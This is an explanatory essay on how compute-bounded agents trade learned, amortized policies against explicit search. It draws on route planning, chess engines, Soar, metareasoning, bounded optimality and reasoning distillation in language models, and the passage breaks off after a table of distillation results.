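# Amortized intuition and explicit search: must every compute-bounded agent balance the two?

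## What amortized policies and explicit search are

An agent, whether a person, an animal or a computer program, can do the computing needed to choose an answer or action either before or after a question comes. It can prepare beforehand by learning a function that maps each situation straight to an answer. This function is called an *amortized policy* because the computing done once in training is spread over every later use. Or the agent can wait for the question, then generate candidate answers or plans and compare them, which is *explicit search*. A *hybrid* system does both. Psychologists draw a similar distinction between fast, habitual thinking and slow, deliberate thinking.

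*Training compute* is computation done before a question arrives. *Decision-time compute* is computation done on one question after it arrives, and language model researchers usually call it test-time or inference compute. The *rate of exchange* between the two is the amount of decision-time compute that a given increase in training compute can replace at equal performance.

### A driving route and a chess move

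Finding a driving route is an everyday example. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard search method, works outward from the starting point, always continuing from the nearest unvisited junction to that point, until it reaches the destination. In *Route Planning in Transportation Networks*, Bast, Delling and colleagues (2015) compared it with methods that prepare the map in advance, using a road network of Western Europe with 18 million junctions. The last column below, calculated from their figures, is the preparation time divided by the time saved on each query.

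| Method | Preparation | Memory | Time per query | Queries before preparation pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search (Dijkstra) | none | 0.4 GiB | 2.2 seconds | – |
| Shortcuts added to the map (contraction hierarchies) | 5 minutes | 0.4 GiB | 110 microseconds | about 140 |
| Distance labels stored at every junction (hub labels) | 37 minutes | 18.8 GiB | 0.56 microseconds | about 1,000 |
| A table of every answer | 145.5 hours | 1.2 million GiB | 0.06 microseconds | about 240,000 |

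A little precomputation makes queries much faster here, but the last step adds very little. Moving from labels to the full table saves half a microsecond per query, so recovering the extra 145 hours of precomputation would take about a trillion queries, on a machine with more than a petabyte of memory. *Optimized Customizable Route Planning in Large Road Networks with Batch Processing* (2026) still reports several seconds for Dijkstra's algorithm on large networks, and still finds that stored labels make queries faster but take up more space.

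These route planners store exact results. A learned policy compresses what it has learned and can answer questions that nobody worked out beforehand, but this introduces errors.

In chess, neither searching every line of play nor storing a move for every position is feasible. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) estimates that following every line to the end of the game would involve about 10¹²⁰ variations. A machine that examined one variation per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A "dictionary" giving the right move for every position would need roughly 10⁴³ entries. Shannon instead proposed looking a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a rough formula: 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn, and small corrections for factors such as mobility. The program assumes that the opponent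 will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so it plays the move with the best worst-case score.

Shannon's design already has most of the parts of a modern system. A *policy* maps a situation to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. A *value function* is a learned estimate of how well things will go from a given situation. Shannon's point count serves the same purpose, but he wrote it by hand. A *world model* predicts what follows from an action, and search needs one to look ahead. In chess, the rules of the game are a perfect world model, whereas a robot usually has only an approximate one. *Tree search* starts from the current situation, branches on each possible action and on what may follow it, and passes the scores at the ends of the branches back to the start.

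*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes how these parts fit together in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without examples of human play. A neural network supplies move probabilities and a value. Monte Carlo tree search uses them to pick the next line to extend, balancing promising moves against moves it has hardly tried. The network evaluates the new position at the end of that line, and the search passes the result back along the line, which changes which lines it extends next. If the search finds a strong reply to a move that the network rated highly, it ends up preferring another move.

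### Where the word "amortized" comes from

To amortize a debt is to pay it off gradually with money put aside at intervals. *Amortized Computational Complexity* (Tarjan, 1985) adapted the word to computer science, where it means averaging running time over a sequence of operations. Tarjan's simplest example is a stack of items, where each operation removes any number of items from the top and then adds one. In a sequence of m operations, a single operation can take up to m steps, but the whole sequence never takes more than 2m, because each of the m items added can be removed only once. In what Tarjan called the banker's view, credits left over from short operations cover the extra steps of long ones.

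The term then entered statistics, where it was applied to *inference*, computing how probable various hidden causes are, given some observations. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) used "amortized inference" for cases where a system does computation up front so that it can answer a wide range of later queries quickly. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) contrasted it with the usual "memoryless" algorithms, which need as much computation to answer the same query twice as to answer two different ones. Gershman and Goodman doubted that the brain works so wastefully, and tested the idea on 146 people, who judged whether officers in a military hierarchy would defect, given what other officers had done. When a simple question came before a harder one that contained it, people's answers to the two were modestly correlated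 (0.28). When the simple question came afterwards, there was no significant correlation. Gershman and Goodman also noted that stored inferences take up memory, which the banking metaphor tends to obscure, so a reasoner has to be selective about which ones it keeps.

The meaning of "amortized" has shifted. Tarjan's guarantee holds for any sequence of operations, but the savings from a learned function depend on later questions resembling earlier ones.

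### The two methods in formulas

Let x be a question, such as a pair of addresses or a chess position, and let J(y; x) measure how bad the answer y is for that question. Explicit search solves a fresh problem for every x:

y(x) = the y that minimizes J(y; x)

Amortization starts from a family of functions f(x; θ), typically a neural network with adjustable numbers θ, and solves one problem for all questions together:

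θ̂ = the θ that minimizes the average of J(f(x; θ); x) over questions x drawn from D

D is the distribution of training questions. After training, answering a question x only requires evaluating f(x; θ̂). For a neural network, that is one *forward pass*, a single run from input to output with a fixed number of steps. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, calls such a model "fully amortized", meaning that it does not use J after training.

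If an expert or a slow solver has already produced good answers, training can instead minimize the average squared distance between f(x; θ) and those answers. Training a fast policy to reproduce the results of a slower process is *distillation*. The learner then doesn't have to compute J, but Amos points out that two answers equally far from the right one may differ greatly in quality. Distillation with this squared distance can also fail when a question has several right answers. If a ship can pass an island equally well on either side, the course with the smallest average squared distance from both good courses lies midway between them and hits the island.

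### When training pays for itself

Suppose that training costs C operations, the finished policy costs p per decision, and a search costs s per decision. After n decisions the policy has cost C + pn in total and search has cost sn. The totals are equal when

n = C / (s − p)

With C = 10¹², s = 10⁴ and p = 1, the break-even point is about 10⁸ decisions. An agent that will face fewer than that uses less compute if it searches each time. The compute needed to run the policy barely affects the result, because s − p is 9,999, which is almost equal to s. The break-even point is therefore roughly the number of searches the agent could have run with the compute spent on training. If each search took a hundred times as much compute, the break-even point would fall to about a million decisions.

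The gap between s and p can be large. Amos timed a network that infers a compact description of an image of a handwritten digit. The network took 0.4 milliseconds for a batch of 1,024 images, while a standard iterative optimizer took about 8 seconds to reach the same quality. A learned policy chose the joint torques of a simulated humanoid roughly 1,000 times faster than optimizing from scratch. Both comparisons leave out C, and Amos acknowledges that training an amortized model often takes more computation than solving the original problems would have.

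The formula also assumes that the policy's answers are as good as search's and that training happens only once. If the goal changed every ten million decisions and each change required full retraining, the policy in the worked example would never save as much compute as its training used. Deadlines, however, can favor a policy. A robot that must correct its balance within milliseconds cannot use a search that takes seconds, even if the search would use less compute over the robot's lifetime.

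### How the two differ besides cost

When the goal changes, a searching agent replaces J and its next answer reflects the new goal. A policy keeps producing answers suited to the old goal until someone retrains it. Work done in advance is easier to adapt if the parts that depend on the goal are kept separate from the rest. For example, one route planner that Bast and colleagues tested first divides up the map without regard to travel costs, and can then take in a new definition of cost, such as current traffic, in about 370 milliseconds. In control problems, the world model is the part most likely to remain valid. Gravity and friction stay the same when a robot gets a new task, but a value function trained for the old task is out of date, and so is any search that relies on it. A designer can also make the goal an input to the policy, which works for goals reasonably close to those in training.

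In *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control*, Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) observe that policies often generalize poorly beyond the situations they trained on, and that planning with a world model can do better there as long as the model is accurate. Even an accurate model may not be enough. In one of their tasks, a simulated robot with 20 joints had to take up a series of target poses. The planner had a perfect simulator and the exact reward function, and it compared 2,000 candidate action sequences per decision, each 30 steps long. With random candidates it scored about 10 points, because the space of possible movements was too large to explore blindly. A well-trained agent scored about 730. When the candidates came from a learned policy that captured typical movements but had no information about the target, the planner's best score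 rose to 178.

Policies and search also err for different reasons. A policy errs because one function has to fit many questions. Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, use the term "amortization gap" for how far the policy's answer falls short of a fully optimized one. Search errs when it stops too early, when its world model is wrong, or when the score it optimizes is flawed. Amos warns that optimizing directly against a learned value estimate may find actions that score very well on the estimate but fail on the real system. More computing does not fix that last kind of error and may make it worse.

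### The range between the extremes

Pure policies and pure searches are the ends of a range. A method between them can use a network to supply a first answer and then improve it with K steps of optimization on J. With K = 0, this is a plain policy. As K grows, the first answer matters less and the procedure becomes more like ordinary search. Amos calls models that use J in this way "semi-amortized", and Marino and colleagues proposed iterative refinement to narrow the amortization gap.

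Other hybrids divide the work differently. Stuhlmüller and colleagues let a learned model propose explanations and a sampling procedure accept or reject each one, so training mostly affects the method's speed, and a long enough run corrects for errors in the proposals. When checking an answer takes little computation, a system can use its policy by default and run a slow solver only when the policy's answer fails. Search can also help train a policy. Byravan and colleagues distilled their planner into a policy that performed as well without planning. Policies that had only learned from the planner's data did not reliably manage this, and the training had to combine imitation of the planner with reinforcement learning (learning from reward). Any flexible hybrid must also decide how much to think, and about what. Making that decision is called *metareasoning*, and it uses computation too.

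### Compute-bounded agents and the dispute about them

A *compute-bounded agent* is one whose time, memory and number of operations are limited enough to affect what it should do. An agent with unlimited resources would not have to balance preparation against search. Shannon imagined two such players sitting down to chess, looking over the pieces, and one of them immediately resigning or offering a draw. Whether an agent is compute-bounded also depends on the task. In Nim, a game of taking matches from piles, a short calculation with binary numbers shows who is winning, and a machine of Shannon's day already played it perfectly. A player who knows the formula has no real choice to make between preparation and search in Nim, but still has one in chess.

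The first question is whether every compute-bounded agent has to balance amortized policies against explicit search on problems of any difficulty. The second is whether a system able to redesign itself would change that balance or be free of it. There are four main views on the first question. One is that such an agent always needs both, because a policy alone is too inaccurate on unfamiliar problems and search alone is too slow. Another is that training can absorb most search, so the agent needs little more than a forward pass when it makes a decision. A third is that an agent's strength comes from the search itself, including the *written reasoning* that language models produce before they answer, and that training mainly makes search efficient. The fourth is that policies and search are not two separate things to balance, since a trained network may carry out something like search inside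 a forward pass, and practical searches depend on learned judgement at nearly every step.

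## The view that every compute-bounded agent must combine the two

The best-known picture of this view is a chart in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990) by Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology. The vertical axis shows preparation, the amount of knowledge a system can apply immediately, counted in rules. The horizontal axis shows deliberation, the number of situations the system examines while it works on one task. Both scales are logarithmic. Curves of equal performance slope down from left to right, so a system with fewer rules can match one with more by examining more situations.

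Newell placed several kinds of system on the chart. Expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, were on the left, with hundreds or thousands of rules and very little search. The chess computer Hitech was far to the right. It had few rules but examined about 175,000 positions a second, or some 30 million in a three-minute move. Human experts were high up on the left because they know a lot but search slowly. Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated in 1973 that expert chess players need between 10,000 and 100,000 familiar patterns of pieces in memory. In *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) put one step of human problem solving at about two seconds, which allows 90 steps in three minutes. Hitech played at master strength, so a human master's knowledge made up for Hitech examining more than 300,000 times as many positions.

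The argument for combining the two rests on the trade-off curve's logarithmic scales, where each notch along either axis is a tenfold increase. The curve alone doesn't prove that a system needs both, since it could run all the way to one of the axes. A system with 100,000 rules needs another 900,000 to move up a notch, but if it examines only one situation per task, it can move a notch to the right by examining nine more. If a notch adds about the same performance on either axis, a system that has put everything into one side can usually improve with less effort by adding to the other. As with the break-even point for training, the comparison also depends on how many tasks lie ahead.

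Even Hitech could search so fast partly because its designers had done some of the work in advance. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) reports that Newell noticed in the 1950s that only 4,000 to 5,000 different legal moves can ever arise in chess. Computers of the time could not store them all in advance. Twenty years later, his observation led to a chip that had every move built into the hardware and tested all of them against the current position in parallel.

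### Search that leaves rules behind

Newell and colleagues began with what a humanlike mind must do. It must act in real time, which favors stored responses. They took an elementary mental operation to last about 100 milliseconds, so a person who must respond within that time can perform only one. But a mind in a changing environment cannot learn beforehand everything it will need. It generally cannot tell which knowledge a calculation will use without doing the calculation.

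They designed their program Soar to meet both demands. Its long-term knowledge consists of if-then rules. At each decision, all the rules that match the situation apply at once and supply preferences among the options. If these preferences determine a choice, Soar acts on it. If they leave no acceptable option, or several equally good ones, Soar reaches an "impasse" and automatically creates a subgoal to resolve it by search. Once the search succeeds, a process called chunking adds a rule that links the relevant conditions directly to the result, so Soar can reach it in one step instead of many when those conditions recur.

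Laird and Rosenbloom describe how this worked in R1-Soar, a partial rebuild of an expert system for configuring computers. R1-Soar started with general knowledge that took a lot of computation to apply, and chunking turned it into fast, specialized rules. A large store of rules would save no time if finding the right one took as long as working out the answer. Another Soar program learned more than 10,000 rules, and in some applications matching did not slow down even with tens of thousands.

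Soar shows that a hybrid can work and that search can supply the material for preparation. It is weaker evidence that an agent will always need both. If the same kinds of problem recur, chunking removes the impasses one by one, so Soar searches less and less, and eventually needs search only for new kinds of problem.

### What to store and what to compute

In *The Compilation of Decision Models* (1989), Heckerman, Breese and Horvitz treated the choice between storing and computing as a decision problem. They analyzed a decision with two options, such as whether to shut down a machine, based on several observations. Compiling such a decision means working out the best action for each combination of observations and storing the results in a table.

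The difficulty is the size of the table. With 10 warning signs that can each be present or absent, it has 1,024 entries, and with 30 it has about a billion. The alternative is to compute each decision when it is needed. If the signs are independent of each other once we know whether the machine is faulty, the presence or absence of each sign has a fixed weight, which is the logarithm of how many times likelier that observation is with a fault than without one. The program adds these weights to a starting number for how common faults are, and shuts down the machine if the total passes a threshold that depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. For 30 signs, thirty additions replace the table of about a billion entries, but they take time at every decision.

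A designer can also build a table from only the most informative signs. A table with 32 entries will almost always give the right action if five of the thirty signs carry nearly all the weight, but will often be wrong if the weight is spread evenly over all thirty. The method of Heckerman, Breese and Horvitz selects observations for the table one at a time, taking into account the value of better decisions, the harm from delay and the memory required. This analysis doesn't guarantee a mixture, since it may be best to compile everything when memory is plentiful and delay is harmful, or nothing when delay does no harm.

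### A common model, and a mainly amortized hybrid

In *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (2022), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that psychology, artificial intelligence, economics, control theory and neuroscience have arrived at the same hybrid design under different names. An agent with this design has a reactive policy, a value function, a world model that it uses for planning, and a perception component that summarizes what has happened so far as a current state.

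The five disciplines did not reach their agreement independently, since ideas from reinforcement learning have shaped both neuroscience and psychology since the 1990s. Planning in Sutton's model can also run in the background, improving the policy for later use without choosing the current action. This background planning is closer to training compute than to explicit search. The model therefore supports having a fast policy and a world model more strongly than it supports searching at the moment of decision.

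Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who has also worked in neuroscience, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, to be a hybrid that relies mostly on amortization. The main reason is that a trained network needs little computation for each answer. Amortization also turns a hard inference problem into one of learning from examples, which current methods handle well. Search has trouble when there are very many possible actions, when outcomes are partly random, or when the agent cannot see the whole situation. Small errors in a world model also compound as a plan gets longer, so practical planning systems usually replan at every step.

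But Millidge does not expect amortization to be enough, because a learned function is unreliable far outside its training data. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough computing power, whereas a learned chess policy has to be trained on millions of games. In Millidge's view, search works best when the choice matters, the effects of actions are predictable and bad plans can be recognized early. People seem to do something similar, relying on habit for familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and important. Millidge is uncertain about the forecast and says there is no good model yet of how best to split a fixed amount of compute between the two methods. The argument explains why both are useful, but not how much search an AGI would need.

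### What a computation is worth

A hybrid has to decide when to stop searching and act. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the standard analysis in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treated each computation as an action with costs and benefits of its own:

value of a computation = expected gain from a changed choice − cost of the time it takes

The agent starts with an action it currently prefers. It estimates how much better its choice would be, on average, after a given computation, and subtracts what it would lose by delaying. If the result is positive, it carries out the computation and then evaluates the next one the same way. When no remaining computation has a positive value, it acts.

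Suppose a traveler can take a bus, which takes 30 minutes, or a train route with a change, which takes 24 minutes if the connection works and 40 if it doesn't. The traveler thinks these equally likely, so the train route averages 32 minutes and, without further thought, the bus is better. But the traveler can use a timetable to work out in one minute whether the connection will work. Half the time it will, and the traveler will switch to the train. Otherwise the traveler will still take the bus. The average trip becomes (24 + 30) / 2 = 27 minutes. This saves three minutes for one minute of thought, so the value of the computation is two minutes. If the computation took four minutes, its value would be minus one, and the traveler should take the bus without doing it.

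Now suppose the train route takes either 31 or 33 minutes. The average is still 32, but the calculation is now worthless because the traveler will take the bus whatever the result. A computation has value only if it might change what the agent does.

The stopping rule can go wrong when it looks only one step ahead. For example, a train route might average 34 minutes and have two connections, each equally likely to make the trip three minutes shorter or longer. Checking a connection takes 12 seconds. One good result lowers the average to 31 minutes, which is still slower than the 30-minute bus, so a single check cannot change the choice and under the rule the traveler stops. But a traveler who checks the first connection, and checks the second only if the first was good, has a one-in-four chance of finding a 28-minute trip. On average, this saves 30 seconds of travel and takes 18 seconds of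 checking, for a net saving of 12 seconds. Russell and Wefald used one-step estimates as an approximation, because evaluating every possible sequence of computations would itself be a very large search.

The analysis fits a hybrid well. A fast policy can supply the action the agent prefers before it thinks, and learned estimates can indicate where more thought might change that preference. But the formula also allows other designs. An agent whose deadlines are so tight that every computation has a negative value should not search at all.

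### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Devika Subramanian took the analysis a step further in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). Classical theories of rationality ask for the best action at every moment, which no real machine can always compute in time. Russell and Subramanian asked for the best program instead. If M is a machine, E is the set of environments it will face, and V(p, M, E) is the average score of program p when it runs on that machine in those environments, then

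p* = the program p, among all those that M can run, that maximizes V(p, M, E)

An agent that runs p* is "bounded-optimal". Time the program spends thinking counts against it, because the environment keeps changing while it runs. Russell and Subramanian illustrated their results with automated mail sorting. A simplified mail sorter, with invented numbers, shows what the definition implies for hybrids.

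The sorter has a quick method that takes 0.1 seconds per letter and reads 90 out of 100 addresses correctly, and a careful method that takes 1.5 seconds and never makes a mistake. A hybrid program uses the quick method on every letter, then the careful one on the 20 out of 100 whose quick readings are least certain. Those 20 include 8 of the 10 that the quick method misread, so the hybrid gets 98 right and takes 0.4 seconds per letter on average. Letters can wait briefly in a queue, but any that the machine doesn't have time to process are left unsorted. The table gives the approximate share of letters that each program sorts correctly.

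| Letters arrive | Quick only | Careful only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten per second | 90% | 7% | 25% |
| One per second | 90% | 67% | 98% |
| One every two seconds | 90% | 100% | 98% |

Each program is the best of the three at one of these speeds, even though the machine is the same and only the time pressure changes. Bounded optimality therefore gives a way to find out which limited agents should be hybrids, but it doesn't imply that all of them should be. In this example the hybrid wins in the middle range, where there is time to think about some letters but not all. It also needs the quick method to give some indication of which letters it has probably misread. If the 20 rechecked letters were chosen at random, they would include on average only 2 of the 10 errors, and accuracy would rise from 90 to 92 percent.

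### Deciding how long to think

Working out the value of a computation also takes computation. Deciding whether that work is worthwhile takes more, and so on without end. An agent that had to deliberate over every decision about thinking would therefore never get started.

The usual reply is that the chain has to end in a fast rule that gives an answer without deliberating. Evolution or a designer may supply the rule, or the agent may learn it. In Soar, the rule is a fixed procedure that starts a search whenever the stored preferences fail to settle a decision. Bounded optimality moves the problem outside the agent, because the search for the best program happens before the agent runs.

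Russell and Subramanian also showed that an agent that doesn't know its deadline can follow a simple schedule instead of deliberating about how long to think. The agent runs a version of its program designed for a deadline of one second, then versions for two seconds, four seconds, eight seconds and so on, and keeps the latest finished answer. Whenever the interruption comes, the last completed run took more than a quarter of the elapsed time. On a machine four times as fast, the schedule therefore does at least as well as a program built for the actual deadline on the original machine, provided that longer runs don't give worse answers.

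This reply is itself an argument for hybrids, because an agent that adjusts its search to the situation needs something fast to control the search. But the argument works in only one direction, since a fast policy doesn't need search the way search needs a stopping rule. The fast part can also be very simple. The rule "always search for ten seconds" is enough to end the regress, and few people would call it an amortized policy in any interesting sense. The argument is stronger if learned rules for controlling search do much better than fixed ones.

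### Learned planning budgets in real-time games

Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Finding the Time to Think*, using versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake in which the game continues while the agent thinks, and versions of the board games Hex and Go in which thinking uses up a player's clock. They note that an agent that naively plans how long to plan can become paralyzed in such settings.

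Their agent has a planner in the style of AlphaZero. The planner's neural network can also act as a "reflex policy", choosing a move without search in about two milliseconds. A second, smaller network, the gate, uses the game state, some of the planner's internal features and the planner's value estimate to decide how long to plan. In the three video games, it chooses between one and four frames of planning, at roughly a ninth of a second per frame. The reflex policy keeps playing while the search runs. The search takes those reflex moves into account, so it plans for the situation in which its own move will take effect. One run of the gate needs far less computation than a search, so the regress ends there with almost no added computation.

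Muppidi and colleagues trained the planner first, froze it, and then trained the gate by reinforcement learning on the results of play. They didn't have to add a penalty for thinking, because delay already lowered the score.

In the video games, each frame allows 32 simulated continuations regardless of the gate's output, so a longer budget doesn't increase the total amount of search. Over four frames, the agent can make four moves with 32 simulations each, or make three moves by reflex and use all 128 simulations on the fourth. The gate determines which moves would benefit most from search.

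The table compares it with the best fixed budget in each game, averaged over 100 episodes. The board-game figures are expected scores in head-to-head play.

| Game | Best fixed budget | Learned gate |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The gate also beat hand-designed rules for managing the clock, the best of which scored 0.46 in Hex and 0.50 in Go. The gates for the three video games achieved similar scores without retraining when the game and the search ran on separate processors.

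The gate learned to behave much as Russell and Wefald's formula would suggest. In Tetris it reacted immediately when the board was nearly empty and almost any placement would do. When the board was about a quarter full or more, it usually planned for two or four frames. In Pac-Man it planned longest when the nearest ghost was far away and reacted immediately when a ghost was close. A nearby ghost makes a good move more valuable but also makes delay more dangerous. In the board games the gate mostly chose the smallest search when time was short and used larger ones more often when there was plenty of time.

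These results support learned control of search, particularly in Tetris, where the score rose by 65 percent. They are weaker evidence that an agent needs search at all, because even the smallest fixed budget included some search. The planner also had a perfect simulator of each game, which few agents outside games have, and the researchers chose the possible budgets by hand.

An agent can manage its own computation well without being a hybrid of intuition and explicit search. In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025), Orenstein, Chen and colleagues modified DQN, a standard method that does no explicit search. A network estimates the value of each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. They let the agent choose how long to repeat an action before looking at the screen again, and subtracted a small penalty from its reward for every decision.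 Over 46 Atari games, this agent averaged 3.6 decisions per second, compared with 12 for ordinary DQN, and scored higher on 75 percent of the games. Both agents made 40 million decisions in training, which gave the slower-deciding agent more game time to learn from, although they found that the games where decisions fell most were not the ones where scores rose most.

### Thermostats, insects and lookup tables

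The word "every" in this view is hard to defend. A thermostat compares the temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off. It does no search, and search would not improve it. In chess positions with seven or fewer pieces, a program can play perfectly by looking up its moves in tables that give the correct result for every such position. A desert ant keeps a running record of the directions and distances it has walked, and uses it to head almost straight home. This takes calculation, but the ant doesn't have to generate and compare several routes.

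A defender of the view could reply that search went into making all of these. Engineers designed the thermostat, computers worked through huge numbers of positions to build the chess tables, and ants evolved through selection among many variants. But computation done before the agent faces a question is preparation. If it also counted as the agent's own search, the claim would be true of anything that took effort to design, and we couldn't use it to decide how the agent should work.

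Another reply is that a thermostat isn't compute-bounded in the relevant sense, since a faster processor would not change what it ought to do. This works for thermostats but not for insects. An ant's tiny brain strongly limits which strategies it can use, and for some tasks the best strategy within those limits may be to do without search. Whether an agent searches can also depend on what counts as the agent. When a honeybee swarm needs a new home, its scouts inspect different sites and advertise them by dancing, until enough of them gather at one site. The swarm as a whole generates and compares candidates, though each bee follows fairly simple rules.

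Some agents, by contrast, need only search. Judging by the break-even figures for route planners, a program that has to find only a few routes on a map should run Dijkstra's algorithm and skip the preparation. Pure search works only when the number of possibilities is manageable, and the simulated robot that Byravan and colleagues tested had too many.

The view is defensible only in a narrower form, which is that an agent facing many varied problems with limited compute will usually do best with both methods. The problems must have enough in common for training to help, but differ enough that a policy small enough for the agent to run makes serious mistakes on some of them. The agent must sometimes have time to think, and it needs a world model or some other way to tell a better answer from a worse one. It also needs a rough sense of when its first answer is likely to be wrong, or it will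 waste search on problems it has already solved. People meet these conditions in much of their lives, and so would an AI system with similarly broad work. The claim sets no minimum for search, so an agent that deliberated on one decision in a thousand would still satisfy it.

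## The view that training can absorb most search

An agent that deliberates on one decision in a thousand still uses both methods, but more training might remove much of that deliberation too. The strongest version of this view is that with enough data and a large enough network, one forward pass can do almost everything that once needed search. Developers would then use search mainly to find good answers for the network to train on, and the finished agent would rarely run it.

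Training can absorb most search only if some function small enough to store gives the right answers and training can find it. Long before anyone could train large networks, researchers were arguing about whether such functions exist.

### The dispute over universal plans

In 1987 Marcel Schoppers proposed that a robot in an unpredictable place should have a reaction ready for every situation. He imagined a robot stacking blocks while a baby knocked them down and moved them. A fixed sequence of actions fails as soon as the baby interferes. Schoppers's "universal plan" gives an action for every arrangement of the blocks, so the robot only has to look at the current arrangement and act.

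Matthew Ginsberg replied in *Universal Planning* (1989) that such a plan is almost always too big to store. He considered a robot with n yes-or-no sensors, which make 2ⁿ possible situations. He represented the plan as a circuit of gates, simple components that each combine two signals into one. In the simplest case, the circuit only decides whether to act. Each situation can have either answer, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) different plans.

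Ginsberg then counted circuits. There are 16 kinds of two-input gate, and each input can come from any of the g gates or n sensors. The number of circuits with g gates is therefore at most

16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1)

Each circuit carries out only one plan, so giving every plan a circuit requires at least as many circuits as plans. The last column below, calculated from his formula, shows how large g must be.

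| Sensors | Situations | Gates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 60 |
| 30 | about a billion | about 20 million |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | about 12 trillion |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | about 7 × 10²⁷ |

The arithmetic is right for a plan picked at random from all possible plans, but useful plans are far from random. The machine with 30 warning signs, for example, needed only 30 additions instead of a huge table. Ginsberg accepted that some plans are small. He argued that anyone who relied on this had to show that real tasks have small plans, and he offered two tasks that he thought did not.

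One task was to stack nine lettered blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks can be arranged in more than 9!, or 362,880, ways. Nils Nilsson had written a universal plan for this task, but it used sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move first to uncover another. Ginsberg objected that these sensors did the planning.

*AI Magazine* printed his article in 1989 (vol. 10, no. 4) with replies from Schoppers and David Chapman. Chapman's reply, *Penguins Can Make Cake*, described a program called Blockhead that solved the fruitcake problem efficiently. A short rule could be enough: find the next block the word needs, set aside the top block if others are in the way, and otherwise add the needed block to the stack. The same rule works for ninety blocks without comparing plans.

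Ginsberg's point about the sensors still matters, because a small plan may depend on a lot of computation in perception. In a modern neural network, the early layers do this perceptual work by turning the raw input into more useful features, and the later layers choose an answer from them. Training has to find features that make the answer easy to compute, since nobody designs them by hand.

### Chess without search

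Ginsberg's other example was chess. Shifting one piece by one square can change the best move, so he saw no reason to think a compact plan could play chess well. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024).

The researchers took 10 million games from the website Lichess and evaluated the positions with Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, which uses search. For each legal move in each position, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning. This produced about 15 billion estimates, which would take a single processor around 24 years. The researchers then trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to reproduce these estimates. The largest version had 270 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

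The network scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. This is technically a search one move deep, since it compares candidates. But the program doesn't explicitly work through the opponent's replies, so any lookahead has to happen inside the network.

In fast games on Lichess, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. The researchers suggested that the ratings differed because people often resign lost positions, while programs play on and are better at punishing tactical mistakes. In a separate tournament among programs, Stockfish, with the same time limit it had when making the labels, rated about 400 points above the network, which means the network would score about 9 percent against it. On 10,000 chess puzzles, the network solved 93.5 percent and Stockfish 99.1 percent. The network made more of its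 mistakes on the harder puzzles.

Some of the network's other failures were less about calculation. It saw only the current position, so it could not tell when a repeated position was about to cause a draw. In easily won positions, where many moves had almost the same score, it could keep moving without finishing the game. For the online games, the researchers therefore used Stockfish to choose among the network's top five moves when all of them had a winning chance above 99 percent. Stockfish helped only in games that were already nearly won, but the online rating still partly reflects that help.

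In a later paper, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers gave a searchless network a better way to represent how squares on the board relate to each other. Their model matched the DeepMind network's strength with about a thirtieth of the computation. The strongest engines still search, however, and they also benefit from better networks.

### Who does the searching

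The DeepMind network learned from Stockfish, an engine that searches, which is consistent with the version of the claim that treats search as a source of training data. The network also did more than store Stockfish's answers. Within a couple of dozen moves, most chess games reach positions that have never occurred before, and the network still played them well.

But the labels limit what the experiment can show. The network learned to imitate an existing teacher and ended up weaker than the teacher. An agent that has to surpass all existing teachers needs another source of good answers.

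AlphaZero gets around this by alternating between search and training. Search improves on the network's moves, training shifts the network toward the search results, and the next search starts from a better network. This works only while search keeps finding improvements. Byravan and colleagues, who distilled a robot's planner into a policy, warn that if the planner cannot improve on the actions proposed to it, copying it can leave the policy stuck at a poor level, which is one reason they added reinforcement learning to imitation.

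Trial and error can also supply the training data without any search. In 2022 DeepMind's program DeepNash learned Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of each other's pieces, by playing against itself. It used no search in training or in play, and ranked among the top three players on the Gravon gaming site. DeepNash supports the strong claim better than the chess network does, because it did not learn from a teacher that searched. But in 2025 Samuel Sokota and colleagues built a stronger Stratego program that combined self-play with search during the game, so search was still useful in a game that a program had already learned to play well without it.

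### Turning written reasoning into direct answers

Language models offer a test outside games. A model can often solve problems by writing out its reasoning that it gets wrong when it has to answer immediately. Distillation is an attempt to train a model to give the better answers without writing out the reasoning.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) at Meta tried this in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*. They had a language model answer questions that had no answer key, using a slower method such as reasoning step by step or rewriting the question first. They kept the answers that were probably right, based on checks such as whether repeated attempts agreed. Then they deleted the intermediate text and trained the model to go straight from the question to the final answer. The table gives approximate accuracy.

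| Task | Direct answer before | Slower method | Direct answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of several words | 30% | 45% | 98% |
| Trivia questions that include a misleading opinion | 52% | 76% | 81% |
| School mathematics word problems | 8% | 53% | 7% |

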